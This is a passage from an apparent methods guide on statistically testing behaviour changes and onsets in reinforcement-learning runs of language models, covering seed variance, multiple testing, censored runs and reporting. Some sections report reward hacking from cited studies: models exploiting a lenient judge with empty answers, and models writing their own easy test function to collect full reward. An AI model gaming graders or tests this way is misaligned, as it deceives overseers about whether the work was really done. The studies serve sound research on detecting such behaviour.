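With a standard deviation of 20 points, the three runs given by the formula would detect a 40-point rise only about 47% of the time, and four would detect it about 75% of the time. Five runs are therefore a reasonable plan for a rise of this size. If they show an average rise of 40 points, its confidence interval will exclude zero as long as the standard deviation is below about 32 points.

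Confirming that a rise exists is easier than measuring its size. If three runs gave an average rise of 40 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, the interval would still extend from 29 to 51 points. Comparing two large rises is harder still. Sahu and Pandey's agent learned one kind of click on 71% of test screenshots, with a standard deviation of 26 points between seeds, and the filter click on 53%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Both rates are far above the untrained model's, but distinguishing them would take about 46 runs for each kind of click, even at a power of 80%.

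### Testing several behaviors at once

Papers often track several behaviors. *ReTool*, by Feng and colleagues, tracks six measures. If none of six independent measures changed, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. The simplest remedy is to name one main measure in advance and describe the others as exploratory.

Researchers who want to make claims about all six can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test uses 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here is Holm's correction applied to six invented p-values.

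| Measure | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with code | 0.004 | 0.0083 | rise confirmed |
| Lines of code | 0.009 | 0.0100 | rise confirmed |
| Correct pieces of code | 0.012 | 0.0125 | rise confirmed |
| Response length | 0.020 | 0.0167 | not confirmed, stop here |
| Point where code starts | 0.030 | 0.0250 | not confirmed |
| Share whose last code runs | 0.200 | 0.0500 | not confirmed |

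Five measures would pass without a correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni's. Holm's method is valid even when the measures are related, as they are when all six come from the same responses. But it raises the number of runs needed. With six measures, the sign test needs at least eight runs to pass the first threshold.

For dozens of behaviors, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported effects, instead of the chance of having any false positives. This suits a search for behaviors to study further, and new runs can then test the ones it finds.

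Testing every step of a curve separately raises the same problem, because 100 steps mean 100 tests. The 2019 guide suggests fixing a rule beforehand, for example that more than 50 of the last 100 measurements must differ significantly, and adjusting the threshold to match. Comparing one early window with one late window avoids the problem because it needs only one test.

### An invented example from counts to verdict

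In this invented example, a group trains a model for 200 steps, with 50 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt at each step. Before training, it decides to run five seeds, each with its own draw of prompts. It will measure the share of rollouts with at least one executed tool call and compare the first five steps with the last five, so each window covers 2,000 rollouts per run. It will test the rise with a 95% t interval and treat 10 percentage points as the smallest rise that matters.

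| Run | Early rollouts with a call | Late rollouts with a call | Early share | Late share | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 1,240 | 31.0% | 62.0% | 31 points |
| 2 | 580 | 960 | 29.0% | 48.0% | 19 |
| 3 | 640 | 1,420 | 32.0% | 71.0% | 39 |
| 4 | 600 | 700 | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5 |
| 5 | 610 | 1,130 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 26 |

The mean rise is 120/5 = 24 points. The runs differ from this mean by 7, −5, 15, −19 and 2 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 664. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 12.9 points. For five runs the half-width is 1.24 standard deviations, or 16 points, so the interval runs from 8 to 40 points.

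The group can conclude that this recipe raises tool use on average, because the interval excludes zero (p ≈ 0.014). It can't conclude that the average rise is at least 10 points, because the interval starts at 8. It also can't conclude that every run rises. With a ρ of 0.5, the standard error of one run's rise is about 3 points, so the 5-point rise in run 4 could be noise.

Other methods give different answers. Pooling all 10,000 early and 10,000 late rollouts gives an interval from 22.7 to 25.3 points, about one-twelfth as wide. The bootstrap interval, from 13.4 to 33.4 points, would have met the 10-point target. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 and would not have confirmed any rise. A group that chose its test after seeing the data could have reported the result it preferred.

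Doubling the number of rollouts would reduce the standard deviation between runs only from 12.9 to about 12.7 points, because nearly all of the variation comes from real differences between the trained models. If the true average rise is 24 points, showing that it exceeds 10 requires about 9 runs by the formula, or about 11 after allowing for the small number of runs. The group should train 11 new runs from scratch and analyze them separately from the first five. If it added runs to the first five until the interval was entirely above 10 points, it would be using the result to decide when to stop.

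## Testing an onset: whether it recurs and at which step

A report that a model began using a tool at about step 100 contains two claims about the recipe, that the behavior appears in most runs and that it appears near that step. Either can be true without the other. A recipe might produce the behavior in every run but at steps scattered between 40 and 400, or it might produce it at step 100 in a third of runs and never in the rest.

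### The share of runs with an onset

If a recipe produces an onset in an unknown share p of its runs, the chance that all n runs show one is pⁿ. An exact 95% interval excludes every p for which the observed count, or a more extreme one, would have a chance below 2.5%. When all n runs show an onset, the lower limit is therefore the p at which pⁿ = 0.025.

| Runs with an onset | Shares compatible with the result |
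|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

If five out of five runs show an onset, the recipe could still produce one slightly less than half the time. Six out of six raises the lower confidence limit to 54%, and showing that at least 90% of runs have an onset takes 36 out of 36.

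Failures are just as hard to interpret. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO failed to teach a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use tools, while a modified version succeeded. If the failure comes from one run, the recipe could still work up to 97.5% of the time.

The interval also assumes that the runs share a recipe. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket, and the trained model can learn to write them. Of 21 runs on hard problems, 12 had such an onset within 300 steps. Treating these runs as interchangeable gives an interval from 34% to 78%, but the runs covered seven judges and three starting models. All three runs with one judge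 had an onset, as did one of three with a second judge and none with a third, which almost never accepts empty answers.

The difference between three out of three and one out of three could easily be chance (p = 0.4). But Lyu and colleagues measured a likely cause before training. They multiplied how often the starting model wrote each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. With the second judge, only one of the three starting models had a product as high as in the other runs with an onset, and that model's run was the one with the onset. Some of the apparent randomness between runs may therefore come from measurable differences between their starting models.

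### A rule for dating the onset

One workable definition of the onset is the first step from which the raw rate stays above a threshold for k steps. Researchers should set the threshold and k before training. Smoothed rates are unsuitable because smoothing delays the curve.

Choosing k involves a trade-off. The table assumes a 50% threshold and a standard error of 13 points per step, as for the smaller *CODESCOUT* model.

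| k | Chance of a false onset within 100 steps at a true rate of 40% | Chance that k readings in a row pass at a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 56% | 47% |
| 5 | 4% | 29% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 8% |

If k is small, noise triggers the rule, and if k is large, the rule can miss a real change for a long time. Using more prompts per point helps, and so does averaging non-overlapping blocks of five steps, although the onset can then be located only to within five steps.

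The choice of threshold affects the onset step even without noise. On the S-shaped curve that starts at 1% and reaches 50% at step 200, the rate passes 10% at step 104 and 90% at step 296. Two papers using these thresholds could report onsets almost 200 steps apart for the same curve.

Published rules differ on how to test whether an onset recurs and at which step it occurs. Lyu and colleagues require the share of test outputs that exploit a flaw to rise 5 points above its starting value in two consecutive tests. They test every 10 steps, so they can't date an onset more precisely than that. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) requires success in ten consecutive tests in one experiment, but accepts the first success in two others.

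Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts show the behavior, and they don't require the rate to stay that high. Their default step has 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so at a ρ of 0.5 the standard error is about 9 points. If the true rate stayed at 40% for ten steps, this rule would declare an onset about three times in four. It therefore tends to date the onset too early when the rate rises slowly.

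### Steady growth that looks sudden

A strict definition of success can make gradual improvement look like an onset. Suppose researchers count only rollouts that complete five tool calls without an error, and the chance that a single call works rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If the calls succeed independently, the share of rollouts that count is 3% when that chance is 50%, 8% at 60%, 17% at 70%, 33% at 80% and 59% at 90%. Most of the increase comes after the chance for a single call passes 70%.

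A logarithmic step axis has a similar effect. If a rate climbs linearly from 10% to 90% over 1,000 steps, it reaches 10.8% at step 10 and 18% at step 100. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to steps 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, so the first two-thirds of the plot look almost flat and the last third rises steeply by 72 points. A logarithmic vertical axis exaggerates early growth instead, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much height as one from 10% to 100%.

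Plotting the log-odds against ordinary steps is a useful check. Under the formula from Hu and colleagues, the S-shaped rise becomes a straight line in this plot if the accuracy gap is steady, so a bend would show that the growth rate changed.

Papers disagree about how suddenly behavior changes during reinforcement learning. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked the frequency of certain words over 1,800 steps and found that their use developed steadily, without sudden jumps. It reports self-reflection and verification as early as step 10 and concludes that the training probably has no "aha moment". *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a long plateau followed by an abrupt surge, in two models and on three sets of programming problems. This recurrence is partial replication, but the measure counts only programs that pass every test, so it hides progress from passing few tests to passing most of them.

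### Detecting a change point

Change-point detection estimates the step at which a curve's level changed. The simplest version tries every possible split, calculates the mean on each side, and adds up each point's squared distance from the mean of its side. The split with the smallest total is the estimated change point.

Here are two invented curves, each with eight block averages.

| Curve | Readings (%) | Squared distances around one mean | With the best split | With a straight line |
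|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10, 12, 8, 10, 50, 52, 48, 50 | 3,216 | 16 | 838 |
| Steady climb | 10, 16, 22, 28, 34, 40, 46, 52 | 1,512 | 360 | 0 |

The method places a change point after the fourth reading in both curves. On the curve that climbs steadily, the split reduces the sum of squared distances by 76% even though there is no sudden change.

A permutation test doesn't distinguish a jump from a climb. It shuffles the readings many times, repeats the search on each shuffled curve, and counts how often the best split fits at least as well as in the real curve. For both curves above, a shuffle can match the original fit only if it puts the four lowest readings on one side and the four highest on the other. This happens in 2 of the 70 ways to divide the readings in half, so the test rejects a flat curve for both with the same p-value of 0.029.

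Shuffling also assumes that neighboring points are independent, which smoothed points aren't. Shuffling breaks up the long waves that smoothing creates, so the original curve looks much more orderly than the shuffled ones and the test produces false change points. Raw points can be correlated too, because each update starts from the previous model and chance changes can accumulate. A change point in such a curve may be real for that run but not recur in another.

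To test whether a change was sudden, researchers need to compare it with a smooth rise:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the raw rates, for example a straight line in the log-odds.
2. Simulate 1,000 curves from it, with the same number of prompts and rollouts per step and the same similarity between rollouts to one prompt.
3. For the real curve and every simulated one, measure how much better the best split fits than the best smooth curve.
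4. Count the simulated curves in which the split has at least as large an advantage as in the real curve. If fewer than 5% do, a smooth rise is an unlikely explanation.

With noisy data, the check will often fail to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one. Estimating how many steps the transition took, with the uncertainty, is then more informative than classifying it.

### How far the onset moves between runs

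No study found for this reference reports when ordinary tool calls begin in repeated runs. The closest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained models to write programs in settings with a deliberate loophole. In one setting, a model can earn full reward by writing its own easy test function instead of solving the problem. This behavior is rewarded directly, unlike code use in *ToRL* or *ReTool*, but the onset data are unusually extensive, covering 325 GRPO runs, including ten seeds for each of eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model.

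They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets, repeating this 100 times. The medians differed by 23.5% on average. For a recipe with a median onset at step 200, another five runs would typically give a median near 150 or 250. Among recipes with a nonzero difference, the average difference ranged from 9% to 45%. All ten runs saw the same prompts in the same order, so these figures probably understate the spread.

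Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from ten runs of a smaller model and predicts the onset for the larger one. Its error was 11.3%, which they present as better than predicting from five real runs. That baseline splits ten runs of the larger model into two groups of five and uses one group to predict the other. The comparison favors the simulator, because if one group happens to get the late onsets, the other gets the early ones. Predicting the median of all ten would miss each group by only about half the difference between them. The simulator still came close to that error without any runs of the recipe it was predicting.

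Sudden changes can also recur at nearly the same step. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several measures of a small model's text changed together around steps 230 to 250 with all five seeds, which is good evidence about the timing.

The onset of a rare behavior may be less predictable because the model has to produce the behavior before training can reinforce it. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the original model gave such empty answers 19 times in 174,760 responses. At 256 responses per step, the first would appear after 36 steps on average, but before step 2 in 5% of runs and after step 108 in another 5%. The behaviors that had an onset collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses first, so a single example wasn't enough. To reach those counts within 300 steps, the researchers had to plant examples in the model's earlier training. Three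 control runs without planted examples had no onset.

### Runs that end without an onset

Suppose five runs of 200 steps have onsets at steps 60, 90 and 150, while two have none. The mean of the observed dates is 100, but this leaves out the two slowest runs. The Kaplan-Meier method keeps them as censored onsets. At each onset, it multiplies the estimated share of runs still without the behavior by

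1 − d / n

where d is the number of onsets at that step and n is the number of runs still under observation without one just before it.

| Step | Runs still without an onset | Factor | Estimated share without an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 90 | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 150 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The median is step 150, the first step at which the share falls to 50% or below. This estimate is imprecise. The range from the earliest to the latest of five onsets contains the true median about 94% of the time, and here it runs from step 60 to somewhere beyond step 200.

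When all runs have the same length, simple counting gives these shares. The method becomes useful when some runs are shorter. A run that crashed at step 100 would count as under observation at steps 60 and 90 and then drop out. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the same treatment for a robot that leaves before it sees an obstacle clear.

Another option is the restricted mean, which counts each run without an onset at its full length. Here it is (60 + 90 + 150 + 200 + 200) / 5 = 140 steps. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports such means next to the number of runs that reached the threshold. The restricted mean depends on run length, so with 400-step runs and no further onsets, it would be 220 steps.

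Deng and colleagues also assign the last step to runs without an onset, which leaves the median correct as long as most runs have an onset. In one recipe, with a learning rate less than half the usual one, the medians of the two groups were the same in every split. That would happen if at most two of the ten runs reached the threshold, because both medians would then always be the last step. The agreement might therefore reflect only the length of training and not when the behavior would have appeared.

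The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to when their onset would have come. If researchers cancel flat runs early because they look unpromising, the estimated onset will be too early. A run whose reward has collapsed may never show the behavior, even if it continues. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, handles a similar problem by treating timeouts as censored and hard failures as events that take infinitely long.

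### Why the average hides the jumps

Suppose five runs each jump from 10% to 90%, at steps 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 respectively. Their average rises from 10% to 26% at step 40, then to 42%, 58%, 74% and 90% at the later jumps. It never jumps by 80 points, and smoothing turns it into a steady climb that happened in none of the runs.

A shaded band hides the jumps in individual runs. At step 100, two runs are at 90% and three at 10%, so the mean ± one standard deviation covers −2% to 86%. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), on training agents to use tools in conversations, plots the range over three runs. From the mean and the range, a reader can calculate the third run's value at any step but can't tell which values belong to the same run over time. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a simulated agent's 50 seeds split into a cluster of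 low scores and a broad spread of higher ones, so the paper plots every seed. Even two curves are worth showing separately, because the seeds can peak at different steps. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy peaked at step 150 with one seed and at the final step, 199, with the other.

Researchers can also shift the curves so that every run's onset falls at step 0 and then average them. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for simulated agents whose learning begins after a flat period of random length. This preserves the shape of a real jump, but with a weak onset rule it can also create a false one. If the true rate is always 40%, each reading has a standard error of 13 points and the onset is the first reading above 50%, the aligned average will be about 35% before step 0, about 57% at step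 0 and about 40% afterward. Requiring the behavior to last reduces this problem, and plots of the individual raw curves would show it.

### When the seed decides whether a curve jumps

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the most detailed evidence that one recipe can produce both gradual and sudden curves. They studied skills that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, so their horizontal axis is usually model size. They trained small models from scratch to count and add, with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition, and tested them on longer sequences than any in training.

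At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sequences and one that failed. As size increased, the share of runs above 20% accuracy grew gradually, with one exception at small depths, while the most common result jumped. In counting, the models trained with seed 93 improve suddenly as size increases, while those trained with seed 205 improve almost linearly. Zhao and colleagues picked these two as the most extreme of the 250 seeds. They note that a seed's initial weights at one size have no meaningful relation to its initial weights at another. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, one per size.

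Such draws can easily produce a jump even when the chance of success rises steadily. If that chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, and each size gets one run, 57% of the curves would show failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. The jump would fall at different sizes in different curves, and most of the remaining curves would go up and down.

Two further experiments used language data. In the first, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four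 options. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same two groups at lower proportions of MMLU data. The paper gives 80 seeds per mixture for this model in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

The second experiment trained small models to turn English statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. In the six-layer models, most runs learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, while some learned the wrong one and scored zero.

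The groups remained visible in measures based on the models' loss, which changes continuously, so strict scoring doesn't explain them. The training loss itself formed a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so a researcher who monitored only that loss would have had no sign that the models had learned different things.

The study shows that two-peaked outcomes occur, but it can't show how often they occur in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. All of its models started from at least partly random weights, while fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights do not. Zhao and colleagues also varied model size and data. The points on a curve over training steps aren't independent draws, because they come from a single model that changes gradually. None of the study's tasks involved tools.

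Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar split in reinforcement learning itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text and applied GRPO on school mathematics problems to checkpoints saved during pretraining. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised accuracy from about 2% to 18% with a favorable seed. With an unfavorable seed, accuracy hardly improved, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell.

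The two runs had nearly identical reward curves on their training problems, but their rewards on separate validation problems diverged partway through. The unfavorable run reached only 10% on validation, all of it credit for using the right format. A behavior curve based only on training batches could miss such a difference, so researchers should also date onsets on a fixed test set. The sensitivity to seeds disappeared by the 10-billion-token checkpoint, which fits the idea that chance matters most while successful rollouts are rare.

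Bansal and colleagues disclose that they report the favorable seed for the early checkpoints, but not how many seeds they tried or how many succeeded. Their result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, but not whether it works in most runs or only a few.

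## What a study with one or two runs can claim

The tests described so far need several runs of one recipe, and most groups don't have them. Liu and colleagues note that papers on tool calling typically report a single run. The usual reason is cost. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), a hospital scheduling study, calls retraining with several seeds the proper check but says that one training run was too expensive to repeat.

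### What repeated runs cost

For small models, compute time is a weak objection to doing more runs. Li and colleagues measured 237 seconds per step for *ToRL* on eight A800 GPUs. At that rate, 500 steps take about 33 hours, and five such runs would occupy one machine for about a week. The interpreter accounts for much of this time, since a step took 118 seconds without it and 288 seconds with two executions allowed.

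The first two rows of the table use the 237-second step. The last two use the run times that Zheng and colleagues reported for their 32-billion-parameter programming models.

| Run | GPUs | Time for one run | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters, 100 steps | 8 | 6.6 hours | 53 | 263 |
| Up to 7 billion parameters, 500 steps | 8 | 33 hours | 263 | 1,317 |
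| 32 billion parameters, with tools | 256 | 16 to 18 hours | 4,100 to 4,600 | 20,500 to 23,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, without tools | 256 | 44 hours | 11,300 | 56,300 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, five runs would cost about $2,600 in the second row and $113,000 in the last. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical frontier run of similar size, in which a 32-billion-parameter model trains on dozens of GPUs for two weeks. With 24 to 48 GPUs, that would be 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and few groups can pay for five such runs.

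Some groups with small models repeat their runs. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) trained for 500 steps on eight GPUs and used three seeds in its multi-seed experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained three seeds with each of three rewards, at $120 to $140 for a run of about 312 steps on four rented GPUs. To save money, the researchers stopped one seed at step 180, another at step 230 and the last at step 312. If cost grows in proportion to steps, the nine runs cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers compare the rewards across seeds only up to step 180, because every run reached that step. An average curve should stop there too, because it would include only two seeds after step 180 and one after step 230.

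A group can also have enough compute for repeated runs but use it to test more variants. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu et al., 2026) changes GRPO so that every rollout has equal weight however many turns it takes. The paper's main results cover 22 combinations of method, model and task, with one run each, using models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Twenty runs would have been enough for four combinations with five seeds each. Trying many variants once is a sensible way to look for ideas, but a group that can do 22 runs can also repeat the few that its main claim depends on.

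The first few repeats are also the most useful. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for simulated agents, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training. On most tasks, seeds beyond the fifth added little.

### Cheaper substitutes

A group that can afford only one run of a large model can train several seeds of a small one to see whether the rise recurs at the small size and how much it varies there. The spread may differ at the large size. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, sensitivity to the seed disappeared once the starting model had seen enough text, so runs of a weak small model could vary more than runs of the large one. Small runs could also miss failures that occur only at scale, such as the reward collapse that Sutawika and colleagues saw in their largest model.

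Restarting several seeds from a checkpoint in the middle of a run uses less compute than running each seed in full, but it tests only the effect of randomness after that checkpoint. Suppose a group has one 500-step run and wants four more versions of it. Restarting at step 100 takes 2,100 steps in total, against 2,500 for five full runs. Restarting at step 400 takes only 900, but the behavior may have settled long before then. Later restarts also miss the early steps, where chance probably matters most because the behavior is still rare. For an onset, the best place to restart is shortly before it. If the new versions have onsets at widely scattered steps, the published onset step was partly due to chance. If their onsets fall at similar steps, the early steps they share could still have determined the result.

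A restart provides evidence about seed variance only if its random choices change. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, restored the saved states of their random number generators whenever they resumed reinforcement learning. That is right for continuing a run, but a restart that did the same would repeat the original random choices. Zhang and colleagues specify that their added seeds are independent runs, not resumed segments of one run.

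Agreement across model sizes or algorithms is useful but harder to interpret. On the household tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method raised final success by 9.4 points for the smaller model and 7.0 for the larger one, and by 1.5 and 4.7 points when they combined it with each of two other algorithms. Four gains out of four would occur by chance one time in 16. The shopping results were mixed, with a gain of 4.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and a loss of 7.8 points at 3 billion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which long rollouts are less tied to failure and the method has less to correct, but with one run per setting, chance would also explain it.

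Retesting saved checkpoints takes little compute and answers questions about the run that produced them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested models before and after training, with and without their image-zooming tool, and calculated confidence intervals for each checkpoint. Such tests can distinguish better tool use from a general improvement, but they can't show whether another run would have improved in the same way.

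*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a study of choosing tools for questions about genomes, shows how much a few more checkpoints can add. It reports the mean number of tools at all eight checkpoints of its GRPO run: 1.33 at step 25, 1.92 at step 50, 2.36 at step 75, and between 2.15 and 2.25 from step 100 to step 200. The researchers chose step 75 using separate development questions, and that checkpoint has the most tools. If they had reported only step 75, readers would have overestimated the settled level by nearly 0.2 tools. The paper describes the tool count as flat from step 50, but the plateau in its figures starts at step 100. It also reports the accuracy of four runs with other settings (43.9% to 45.6%, against 45.5% for the main run), but not their tool counts.

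Publishing the raw logs, rollouts and checkpoints lets other people recalculate the noise, undo the smoothing or apply a different onset rule. Feng, Xie and colleagues promise to release every raw answer from their tests and the scoring scripts, so that anyone can recompute the scores without running a model. Logs can't supply the missing runs, but a released configuration lets others add them, though they should not expect to match the published curve. In the simulated driving experiments in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), total reward differed by as much as 47% between paired reruns, so the paper advises others to reproduce the averages over seeds and their intervals, not an individual curve.

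### When one seed is enough

Verma argues that one seed can support a bounded measurement but not a claim about a training gain or stability. His example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. Using one seed, he measured how many of the guesses the main model accepted. The result had a standard deviation of 0.082 across prompts and varied by 1.6 points across sampling temperatures, so he put the uncertainty at ±2 points. He also accepts speed measurements from one seed if they cover repeated batches. He rejects a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning because the difference between seeds could be larger.

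He applied the rule to his own earlier findings and retracted one. He had claimed, from a single seed, that storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers did not harm its quality.

The distinction is sound, but Verma's principle goes further than his example supports. He considers it honest to report a single seed when signals inside the trial show that the variation between seeds must be small. This holds for guessed tokens, where the spread over prompts and temperatures covers most of what could change, but not for training, where *Why2Speak* found significant effects with opposite signs.

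Verma's distinction applies to claims about behavior rates. The share of rollouts that call a tool at one checkpoint is a bounded measurement, and so is the difference between two checkpoints of the same run. "The recipe raises tool use" is a claim about a training gain, while "tool use begins near step 100" is a claim about stability, because it implies that the step would hardly change with another seed.

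Feng, Xie and colleagues trained a model to describe numerical time series in words, with and without a final stage of reinforcement learning. The model with that stage stated 0.95 more numerical facts per description than the one without it (95% interval 0.86 to 1.05). They trained each version once, so the narrow interval establishes that these two models differ, but it does not show how many facts another run of the same stage would have added.

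Very large rises are a partial exception. If a recipe had no effect on average and the standard deviation between runs were about 20 points or less, a single run would show a change of at least 40 points less than 5% of the time. Most of the spreads reported in the studies discussed here are smaller than that. But Sahu and Pandey's agent, which learned to click a search filter, had a standard deviation of 35 points between seeds, and one run isn't enough to tell whether a recipe varies that much.

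### What a second run adds

Two runs are much better at exposing an unreliable result than at confirming a reliable one. If a recipe produces a rise in half of its runs, two runs will disagree half the time and both show the rise a quarter of the time. When both show it, the 95% confidence interval for the true share still extends down to 16%. Two runs also give almost no information about the spread between runs. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half to 32 times the calculated one, and the 95% t interval for the mean extends nine calculated standard deviations either side.

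Zhang and colleagues later added 12 runs, with two seeds for each method they repeated. On the shopping task, the two added runs of ordinary GRPO reached final success rates of 47.7% and 46.9%, while their original run of the same method and model had reached 65.6%. All three runs lasted 150 updates with the same batch size and learning rate, though other settings may have differed. If the recipe was the same, the standard deviation across the three runs is about 11 points, compared with 0.6 points for the two added runs alone.

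The added runs supported the main claim. On the household tasks with the larger model, the new method scored 87.5% and 85.2%, against 71.1% and 69.5% for ordinary GRPO. Another result depended on the seed. One half of the method, used alone, had a higher average success over training than the full method with one seed and a lower average with the other. Zhang and colleagues call their means and standard deviations descriptive, which is appropriate for two runs. They also disclose that they left out runs affected by bugs and all the added runs for two other settings, so a reader can't tell whether those runs would have agreed with the reported ones.

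### Disclosing a single run

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports results from one training run per configuration, with each checkpoint tested three times. One method led another by 2.6 points over 1,442 tasks, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.3. The paper states that such intervals describe variation across tasks for these checkpoints, not variation from retraining.

Feng, Xie and colleagues give the same warning in their appendix, adding that their intervals also don't account for variation from model selection and repeated testing. They name the seed (42) and explain how they picked the reported checkpoint. In their abstract, however, they say that the model's lead survives significance tests but don't mention that there was only one run. The single run matters little for the comparison with outside models, which concerns one finished model that anyone can test again,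 but it does matter for the comparisons between their own training recipes.

One sentence can be enough to qualify a single-run result. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compares its method with GRPO over five seeds and adds a single run of GRPO with larger batches. It labels that run "a point estimate without training-seed confidence intervals" and doesn't use it in place of the five-seed comparison.

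Conference rules encourage this kind of disclosure but don't require repeated runs. Each submission to NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, includes a checklist that reviewers see. Under its instructions, "yes" is preferable, but "no" is acceptable with a justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. A paper with one run can therefore comply by disclosing that. Readers still have to check what any error bars cover, because they may cover test questions rather than training runs.

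### What to report

A paper should answer the questions listed earlier for judging a curve, such as what data each point rests on and what a shaded band means. It should also give:

- The number of runs the group started, finished and left out, with reasons. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that 19 of its 20 chains of GRPO training finished and identifies the one it excluded from an average.
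- What the seed changed. In *DAGent* (2026), it set the order of the data and the starting values of the adapter.
- The definition of the behavior.
- The planned horizon and the step at which each run ended.
- The rule for choosing checkpoints. *GCPO* (2026) used the same step for every method and seed on a given benchmark.
- The raw curve of every run.
- The versions of the model, software and test scripts. Verma traced one result that wouldn't reproduce to a changed software library, not to the seed.

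The wording of a claim should match the runs behind it. The examples below reuse the invented runs from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| One run | "In this run, the share of rollouts with an executed tool call rose from 31% in the first five steps to 62% in the last five. We trained this recipe once." |
| Two runs | "The share rose in both runs, by 31 and 19 points. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread." |
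| Five runs, for a rise | "Over five training seeds, the share rose by 24 points on average (95% t interval from 8 to 40). The rises in single runs ranged from 5 to 39 points." |
| Five runs, for an onset | "The share passed 50% and stayed above it for five steps in at least 3 of 5 runs, at steps 60, 90 and 150. The other two runs ended at step 200 without an onset." |

The last example has "at least" because the onsets of the other two runs are censored.
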